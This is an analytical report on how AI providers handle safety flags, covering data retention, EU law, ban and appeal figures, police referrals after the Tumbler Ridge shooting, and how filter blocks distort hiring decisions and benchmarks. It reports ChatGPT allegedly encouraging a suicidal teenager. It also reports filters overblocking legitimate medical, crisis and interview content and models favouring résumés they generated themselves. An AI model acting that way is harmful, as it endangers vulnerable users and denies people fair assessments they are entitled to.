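Anthropic now plans to keep conversations with its most capable models for thirty days, including those of customers whose data it has not been keeping at all. According to Anthropic (2026), by April it had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. One reason to keep conversations is that someone preparing a cyberattack or a biological weapon can spread the work over many harmless-looking requests. Another is that criminals sometimes take over a customer's account and use it against that customer. Anthropic has seen such attacks, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. This also weakens the reassurance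 about the contractors, because one person could have held many short conversations.

Keeping these records puts customers' privacy at risk. A customer who asks the pharmacy how many tablets are too many may be thinking of suicide, and a self-harm flag next to her name is sensitive even if it is wrong. The longer a record is kept, the more people can read or steal it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the plan as a standard argument for keeping security logs, but predicts that some highly regulated customers will leave over it.

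A deployer can reduce the conflict by keeping the text and the rest of the record for different periods. Scores, thresholds, versions and outcomes take up little space and reveal less about the user than her words do. The pharmacy might keep this data for a year but delete the text after a month, unless the case is still open or a reviewer has chosen the text for a random sample. It can also store a hash of the deleted text and use it to check any copy of the conversation the customer later produces. Hashing protects long texts better than short ones, since anyone who obtains the hash of a one-word answer can guess the word.

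Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market, and oversee its use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, under Articles 19 and 26 respectively. Other laws can change that period, especially data protection law, which generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The provider is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market. For a hiring tool, that may be the firm that built the tool rather than the company that developed its language model.

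These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, where people may also have a right to an explanation. An ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't on that list. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

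Article 12 prescribes fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems it describes what the logs are for, so an employer can't copy a list of fields from the Act. A block that removes part of an applicant's file from a summary would plausibly count as an event worth logging, because it bears on whether the system works properly. But Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the company controls. If the model provider returns a category but no score, the employer can't keep the score, and six months later the provider may have deleted the conversation. The employer would have to arrange access to both in its contract with the provider before any applicant complains.

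## When does a flag justify action against the user?

A provider can also respond to a flag by warning the user, suspending or closing her account, or reporting her to the police. Unlike a mistaken account closure, a police visit prompted by a mistaken report can't be undone.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag possible violations. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. Under this procedure, the reviewer, not the classifier, decides whether to dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.

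If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop her from opening new ones. She can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

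Banning a user requires evidence that she broke the rules, while reporting her to the police requires a prediction that she will hurt somebody. Response classifiers are built to detect rule violations, and even a perfect one wouldn't predict whether a user will hurt somebody.

Anthropic's procedure starts in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several classifiers can monitor a conversation at once for different harms. Self-assessment also marks conversations for review. Anthropic can then warn the user, suspend her or close her account. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic's transparency page gives no threshold for reporting a threat of violence to the police.

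### Bans, appeals and reversals

The same page, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), gives enforcement figures for each half-year. The percentages below are calculated from them.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
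| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at about the same rate, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have become better at correcting them.

Neither the 10.6% nor the 0.37% is a false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmless accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

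We can't tell from the figures what share of bans were wrong either. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrong bans. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, while some innocent users give up or open another account. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong ban, or reverse a correct one to give someone a second chance.

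Many of the bans may have nothing to do with what Claude wrote, since Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available. To find out how often its classifiers lead to wrongful bans, the company could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of the bans that followed a classifier's flag, including ones that nobody appealed.

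OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate path. US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026:

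| How Anthropic found the material | Reports |
|---|---|
| Matching the hash of a known file | 12,614 |
| A classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 254 |

Hash matching compares a code calculated from an uploaded image with the codes of images people already identified as abuse. A match is therefore strong evidence about the file, though the database could contain mistakes. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, so its flags have the usual problem of false alarms. About 84% of Anthropic's 15,079 reports came from hash matching and 13% from the classifier. The reports therefore shouldn't all be cited as evidence of how well a classifier works, and most of them concern what users uploaded rather than what Claude wrote.

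The number of reports can't be compared with Anthropic's figure for the previous half-year, which counted pieces of content (5,005) rather than reports. It also doesn't measure the number of offenders. OpenAI's total for the first half of 2026 was 126,597 reports, but OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that its totals include supplements to earlier reports.

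OpenAI announced a classifier for previously unseen abuse images in November 2026. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive (1/0.52). A reviewer would also want to know what share of flagged images were abusive, since that share could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 96%.

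OpenAI also added a milder penalty. A user who tries to get ChatGPT to produce such material loses access for 24 hours and sees a warning that points to specialised support. Repeated violations still lead to a permanent ban.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline "but never stopped" it.

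According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the family's allegations, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. If those scores were calibrated, at least about 100 of the 181 messages concerned self-harm. A threshold of 90% would still have given OpenAI 23 occasions to send the account to a reviewer. If the family is right, the classifier detected the problem many times and nobody acted on it.

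Courthouse News reports the parents' claim that the last image their son uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had discussed suicide for months. A system that scores each item separately can miss a risk that is clear from the whole history. The complaint also describes a tenfold increase in messages with self-harm language between January and April, a warning sign that only the history could reveal.

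OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he began using it. This could be consistent with the allegation, reported by Fortune (2025), that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. Advice from a chatbot is also not the same as a response from a person.

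A California court has grouped the case with 11 others, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports. The cases were still in court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done with the flags than whether it should have acted. In 2025 it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. That autumn it introduced parental controls. If its system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who can choose a trusted contact.

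These alerts may not work reliably yet. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media with more than a dozen accounts. Parents got alerts late or not at all, and the only accounts that triggered alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. Waiting for weeks of evidence would reduce false alarms, but a teenager's crisis can develop much faster.

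### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, and five students and a staff member at the local secondary school. She then killed herself.

OpenAI's abuse detection had identified her ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company banned her and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold, which Seek Your Sounds gives as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were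 contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Here the automated system found the right account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI imposed its strongest penalty. The dispute is about what those people decided. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The province also argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Survivors and victims' families have filed another 37 lawsuits, seven in April and 30 in September (The New York Times, 2026).

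Whether a call would have prevented the attack depends on what the police could have done with the information during the eight months that followed. The chats would help answer that, but OpenAI has given them only to the RCMP, and provincial officials say it has refused to share them.

The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). If reviewers think a user may be dangerous, banning the user without telling anyone can make things worse, because the user can continue elsewhere and the provider no longer sees the warning signs. This is a reason to decide on a referral at the same time as the ban, but not a good reason to leave the account open.

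OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reports. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI had said that it would have reported the case to the police under its changed rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It is easy to write a rule that catches a known case, but harder to write one that does so without also reporting many harmless people to the police.

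### Reporting sooner or holding back

The argument for reporting sooner is that a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary police visit. If it is 10,000 times as bad, minimizing expected harm means reporting when the chance of an attack is above about 0.01%, or 0.02% if a report would prevent only half of the attacks. Both thresholds are very low for a company that reports only "imminent and credible" risks.

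But a threshold of 0.01% means that, in the least certain cases, police would visit 10,000 people to find one real attacker. Visits on that scale would take officers away from other work, and some would go badly. OpenAI made a version of this argument after Tumbler Ridge, saying it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing.

A Florida case supports reporting threats earlier. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and deputies checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. Police arrested him that month, and in August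 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges. Under a plea deal, he received eight years' probation and no prison time.

The woman's own records confirmed that the danger was real. Still, the case shows how little a conversation can prove on its own. The man told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The sheriff's office received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, so an officer couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or tried to calm him down. 박 dates the threats to March, so his deadline had probably passed before local police saw them.

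OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there is no baseline either. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether it reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge. Nor can anyone estimate how many referrals were false alarms without knowing how many the police found credible. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The first report would be far more useful if it included earlier referral totals and the number of referrals the police found credible.

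Other evidence of missed attacks is hard to interpret. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* describes a list, presented to a British public inquiry, of more than 30 cases in which attackers allegedly used AI to prepare. The list would support reporting users earlier only if it showed which attackers a provider had flagged beforehand and how many other users looked just like them.

Privacy is a weaker argument for restraint in the Tumbler Ridge case than in general. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the US and the EU already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, so the company could choose whether to report the user. Privacy is a stronger objection to a broad reporting rule, because reviewers would have to read many more private conversations to decide which to report.

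Acting on flags may also discourage people in distress from talking. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* mentions an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. If they knew that a conversation could bring the police to their home, some might tell nobody. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure whether children stop reporting abuse when a company changes its rules.

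The evidence supports lowering the threshold for careful human investigation more than it supports lowering the threshold for calling the police. An investigation takes staff time and intrudes somewhat on privacy, but it doesn't send an armed officer to anyone's home. If the allegation about the overruled reviewers is true, the Tumbler Ridge case shows that investigators also need a way to challenge a decision not to report. For users who may hurt themselves, a parent or trusted contact will often be a better first call than the police.

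Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also plans to intervene earlier, by letting ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. That could interrupt an escalating conversation, but it could also cut off someone trying to talk herself out of violence.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Users in the European Union may have more rights when a provider restricts their accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal and prohibited content, has rules on giving reasons, handling appeals and reporting error rates.

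Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service removes a user's content or closes her account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule she broke, any use of automated tools, and how to contest the decision, so "You violated our usage policy" would probably not be enough.

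Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. These platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't use automated tools alone to decide the complaints. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

Article 15 requires yearly reports on content moderation that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. A company that based its figure on successful appeals would have the same problem as anyone who reads Anthropic's reversals as an error rate.

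The counts in these reports are also easy to misread. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says it may take several actions over one piece of content and counts each separately. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count may include people who never lost access.

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower bar than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, so a provider that reported only risks meeting OpenAI's threshold could break this rule where it applies.

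It is hard to tell which parts of a chatbot service the DSA covers, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store or spread what users post, and a private conversation with a language model doesn't fit that description neatly. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic reports only on "some aspects" of Claude.ai and doesn't name them in its overview. Web search is probably one, because the overview describes how Anthropic and its search provider block certain web addresses. A user in the EU who loses her account over an ordinary conversation can appeal to Anthropic, but she can't tell from the overview whether she could also take her case to an outside body.

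## What if the blocked response was meant to inform a decision about someone?

A flag can also harm someone who has never used the language model. For example, an employer might use a model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. If a nurse's application describes her work with overdose patients, a classifier might block the model's answer. The classifier only compared text with a policy on harmful content, so it didn't assess the nurse, and the block leaves the employer without the model's assessment of her.

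The employer's software may still record a result for the applicant. If it invites only people for whom the model's answer contains "yes", a blocked answer has the same effect as a "no". A program that checks references for misconduct, and alerts a manager only when the model reports some, will treat a blocked answer as a clean record. Another program might copy the category of the block into the applicant's file, where a manager reads "violence" next to the name of someone who used to work in a women's refuge. A programmer can cause any of these errors by accident, since some providers return blocked responses with a success code.

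Researchers who test models also have to decide how to count blocked answers. *MedAlign* (2023) tested how well models answer questions about health records. A content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud left 44 of the 303 questions without an answer from at least one version of GPT-4, probably because the records describe anatomy. The researchers first counted the missing answers as incorrect, then compared the models again on the other 259 questions. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well models detect mental health crises, reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's results both with and without the 14 of 600 cases that Google's filter blocked. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports a test on 200 emergency department notes. A filter blocked the answers for three of them, and the researchers excluded those notes. Excluding them is defensible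 in a study of accuracy, but a hospital using the model couldn't exclude the patients.

Whether blocks count as wrong answers can change a result completely. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides problems in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. If blocks count as wrong answers, its overall score is at most 2.3% (14 out of 600). If they are excluded, it is above 90%. *EnigmaForge* points out that a benchmark that scores refusals as failures is partly ranking models by how often a filter lets them answer. Software that rejects applicants after a block is likewise judging them partly by whether a filter let the model answer.

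### Missing answers are rarely random

The harm done by missing data depends on why it is missing. If every answer is equally likely to go missing, which statisticians call "missing completely at random", the remaining answers are a smaller but still fair sample. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts safety refusals in this category, along with slow connections and exceeded rate limits. That may be convenient for a simulation, but a classifier blocks answers based on their content, which depends on whom the text is about.

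*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which a user is in crisis, with the users' messages written by clinicians. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts, or 7.5%. The rate was 34.2% in conversations about escalating behaviour and 0.8% in those about suicidal thoughts, so the filter mostly stopped replies to agitated people rather than to those at the most direct risk of death. If a clinic used the model to sort incoming messages and its software treated an empty reply as "no crisis", the patients it missed would mostly be agitated ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway they used to reach the model.

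Scoring empty replies as zero also changed which model ranked higher. With those zeros included, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 0.716 to 0.694, but on the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5 led by 0.749 to 0.726. Fable 5.1 led in the first comparison because it replied more often.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured how missing answers affect a statistic about people. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, a common technique in studies of representation, and compared its labels with what the voters had reported themselves. Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, compared with 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Its labels were correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity, a conventional tool that labels everyone. But on the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity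 was correct 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's apparent lead came from leaving out difficult names.

In the sample, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. According to Haiku's labels, the gap was 10.3 years. Because the researchers knew every voter's race, they could split the error in two:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat\Delta - \Delta_S)}_{\text{wrong labels}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_S - \Delta)}_{\text{missing labels}}$$

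Here $\Delta$ is the true gap, $\hat\Delta$ is the gap computed from Haiku's labels, and $\Delta_S$ is the true gap among the voters Haiku labelled. Missing labels caused 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labelled were younger than average. The missing labels came from the model's own refusals and uncertainty, so the percentages don't apply to classifier blocks. But a classifier that blocks some groups' text more often can distort a result in the same way.

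Good overall results can also hide the loss of individual accounts. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to pick out themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other community violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, often because they treated the men's experiences as too graphic, and they ignored up to 65% of what some of the men had said. The best runs still matched all 11 main themes that human readers had found, though matches were easy because the runs produced thousands of candidate themes. Losing most of one man's account can have little effect on a summary of 21 interviews, but it would undermine a decision about that man.

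Classifiers can add to this unevenness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that filters and guardrails flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, and that people would have kept the content in 91.3% of the cases a guardrail flagged. A classifier could therefore be more likely to block a response about an applicant if it mentions that she volunteers for a charity that helps one of these groups.

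### Nineteen lost places

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the employer, and 1,000 of them have worked in health or computer security. Without any blocks, the model would select half of each group. A classifier blocks the model's answer for 2% of those 1,000, because their files mention drugs, injuries or malware, and for 0.2% of the other applicants. The software rejects everyone whose answer is missing.

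| | Health or security | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Blocked answers | 20 | 18 |
| Blocked applicants the model would have selected | 10 | 9 |
| Applicants selected in the end | 490 | 4,491 |
| Selection rate | 49.0% | 49.9% |

Nineteen applicants lose a place because the filter blocked a response about them, although it did not assess the applicants themselves. Applicants from health or security are ten times as likely as the others to lose a place this way.

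The usual American test for discrimination in hiring wouldn't detect this. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) applies this threshold to language models. In the example the ratio is 49.0/49.9, or about 0.98. If the groups would otherwise have the same selection rate $s$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their block rates, then

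$$\text{ratio} = \frac{(1-b_1)\,s}{(1-b_2)\,s} = \frac{1-b_1}{1-b_2}$$

With $b_2$ at 0.2%, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if $b_1$ is above 20.2%, so the classifier could block one health worker in five and the employer would still pass. A test of statistical significance wouldn't help either, because chance could easily produce a difference of 0.9 percentage points in groups of this size. The employer probably wouldn't calculate this ratio anyway, because the rule compares sexes, races and ethnic groups, not occupations.

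The employer can see the problem easily if it counts blocks instead of selections. If blocks were spread evenly across applicants, about 4 of the 38 would affect the health and security group, but 20 do. The employer also has time to correct every case. At ten minutes each, a recruiter could read all 38 files in under six and a half hours, and job applicants, unlike chat users, expect to wait for days.

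### What to do with each outcome

The next step depends on why the answer is missing, because retrying often fixes a server fault but seldom helps after a block. Rein and colleagues ran every conversation three times. Fable 5 returned a blank in 66 of them, and in 46 of those it did so in all three runs, always at the same points in the conversation. When the researchers instead sent the affected conversations to Claude Sonnet 5 through the same provider, it answered all of them.

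An employer can choose correctly only if it recorded why the response was missing. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, GPT-5.2 returned blanks for 73 of 220 prompts written as if by a physician and for none of the 220 written as if by a layperson. The researchers' software labelled nearly all the blanks as filtered. But those responses had also used the full allowance of 2,048 tokens, so the model may have run out of tokens before it wrote any visible text. If so, the remedy was a higher limit. The researchers couldn't tell whether a filter or the limit had caused the blanks, because they hadn't saved the provider's stated reason for ending each response.

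For the outcomes that a record should distinguish, these rules follow:

| Recorded outcome | Next step |
|---|---|
| Checked and clear | Use the answer, after confirming that it contains an assessment rather than a model refusal |
| Checked and flagged, text withheld | Send the file to a qualified second model, or to a person if there is none |
| Checked and flagged, text delivered | Have a person read the file before anyone uses the answer |
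| Not evaluated | Run the check again, then send the file to a person |
| Stopped midway | Discard the fragment and treat the answer as withheld |
| Answered by another model | Use the answer only if that model is qualified for the task |
| Technical failure | Retry a fixed number of times, then use a qualified second model or a person |

If none of these steps produces an assessment in time, the employer should suspend the decision. No row ends in a default verdict, favourable or unfavourable. Suspension can also do harm, since someone who applies for emergency housing and hears nothing for a month is no better off than someone whose application failed. A suspended case therefore needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and a benefits office should keep paying existing benefits in the meantime.

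If someone deletes the sentence that triggered the block and tries again, the model will answer based on an incomplete file. For the nurse, the deleted sentence might describe her best qualification. Something similar happened in *MedAlign*, where one set-up split long health records into pieces and sent them to GPT-4 one at a time. If the filter blocked one piece, the model could keep its answer from the others. This reduced the number of errors, but the model may sometimes have answered without reading the relevant page. If the employer splits files, its records should show which parts the model read.

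Each applicant should also have a separate conversation. In Rein and colleagues' test, the software kept empty replies in the conversation history, and 84.9% of the turns after an empty reply were also empty, compared with 1.4% of other turns. Some of those conversations would have triggered the filter again anyway, but if an employer assesses applicants in a single conversation, a blocked response about one applicant could cause the response about the next to be blank too. With Anthropic's fallback, the next applicants in that conversation might also go to the second model.

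### Can a second model take over?

A second model is qualified if it does this task well and its answers mean the same as the first model's. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the main model selects 50% of applicants and the second model, which is stricter, selects 40%. Of the 20 blocked applicants from health and security, the second model would select 8 instead of 10. That is far better than selecting none, but those 20 people are still judged by a stricter standard because of the words in their files.

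The employer can test for this by running both models on, say, 400 files that neither filter blocks. A 10-point difference in selection rates would be too large to attribute to chance. The employer should also compare results for different groups, since two models can select the same number of people but favour different groups. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that some models favoured certain demographic groups when they had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

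A less obvious mismatch can arise when applicants use AI to write their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favor résumés they generated over those written by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models they tested. An applicant who polished her résumé with the employer's main model could therefore have an unfair advantage that disappears if a block sends her application to another model.

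In Pipal and colleagues' study, using pyethnicity to supply the labels that Haiku hadn't given reduced the error in the age gap from 6.0 years to about 0.1, because the missing voters were back in the calculation. But pyethnicity added its own mistakes, and the combined labels were worse than Haiku's alone for estimating the difference between White and Black voters in registration as Democrats. The true difference was 53 percentage points. Haiku's labels understated it by 19 points and the combined labels by 26.

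If the second model is nearly as good as the first and triggers fewer blocks, the simplest solution is to use it for everyone. The employer gives up a little accuracy, but all applicants face the same standard.

### Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

People can improve on an automated result. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and more deliberation made the outcome fairer. But recruiters who search for themselves aren't reacting to an existing verdict. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of automated hiring, warns that a score can anchor reviewers, so that they look for reasons to confirm it.

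Experiments have found strong effects of this kind. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the most experienced about 45%.

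*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment on hiring, in which 528 online participants chose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that didn't favour any race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, participants followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so real recruiters might resist biased recommendations more, or they might resist less if they had hundreds of files to review before a deadline.

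*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a more encouraging study of real decisions, examined a child welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could notice that the score didn't fit. This is the closest of these cases to a blocked response, because a fault had spoiled the automated output and the reviewer still had the file.

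Reviewers' judgement isn't always better, though. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who overrode the results more often tended to hire people who did worse. So an employer shouldn't assume that a reviewer's verdict on a blocked file is correct just because a person reached it.

None of these experiments tested what a reviewer does with a file marked "blocked". A reviewer who sees "cyberattack" next to a security engineer's name may well think less of him, so it is safest to show her the application without the flag. The employer can mix blocked files with randomly chosen ordinary ones so that she doesn't know which are which. Her decisions on the ordinary files will also show whether she is stricter than the model. If she selects 30% of those and the model selected 50%, the blocked applicants are again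 being held to a stricter standard.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If software rejects the nurse after a block and nobody looks at her file, Article 22 very probably applies, since the rejection is automatic even though the classifier was checking for dangerous text.

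A company may be subject to the rule on automated decisions even if someone else issues the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender might not know how it was calculated.

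The same reasoning could cover a firm that sells suitability scores to employers who nearly always follow them. It fits a content classifier less well, because a score for dangerous text isn't a prediction about the applicant. The employer that rejects the applicant because of the block is the more natural target.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to a regulator or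 court, which weighs the customer's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

An honest explanation to the applicant would be that a filter stopped the assessment and the software recorded a rejection. It would be false to say that the applicant didn't meet the employer's criteria. An employer that kept only the final result couldn't give the honest explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to tell people when they are subject to such a system. For hiring, both articles apply from 2 December 2027, like the logging duties.

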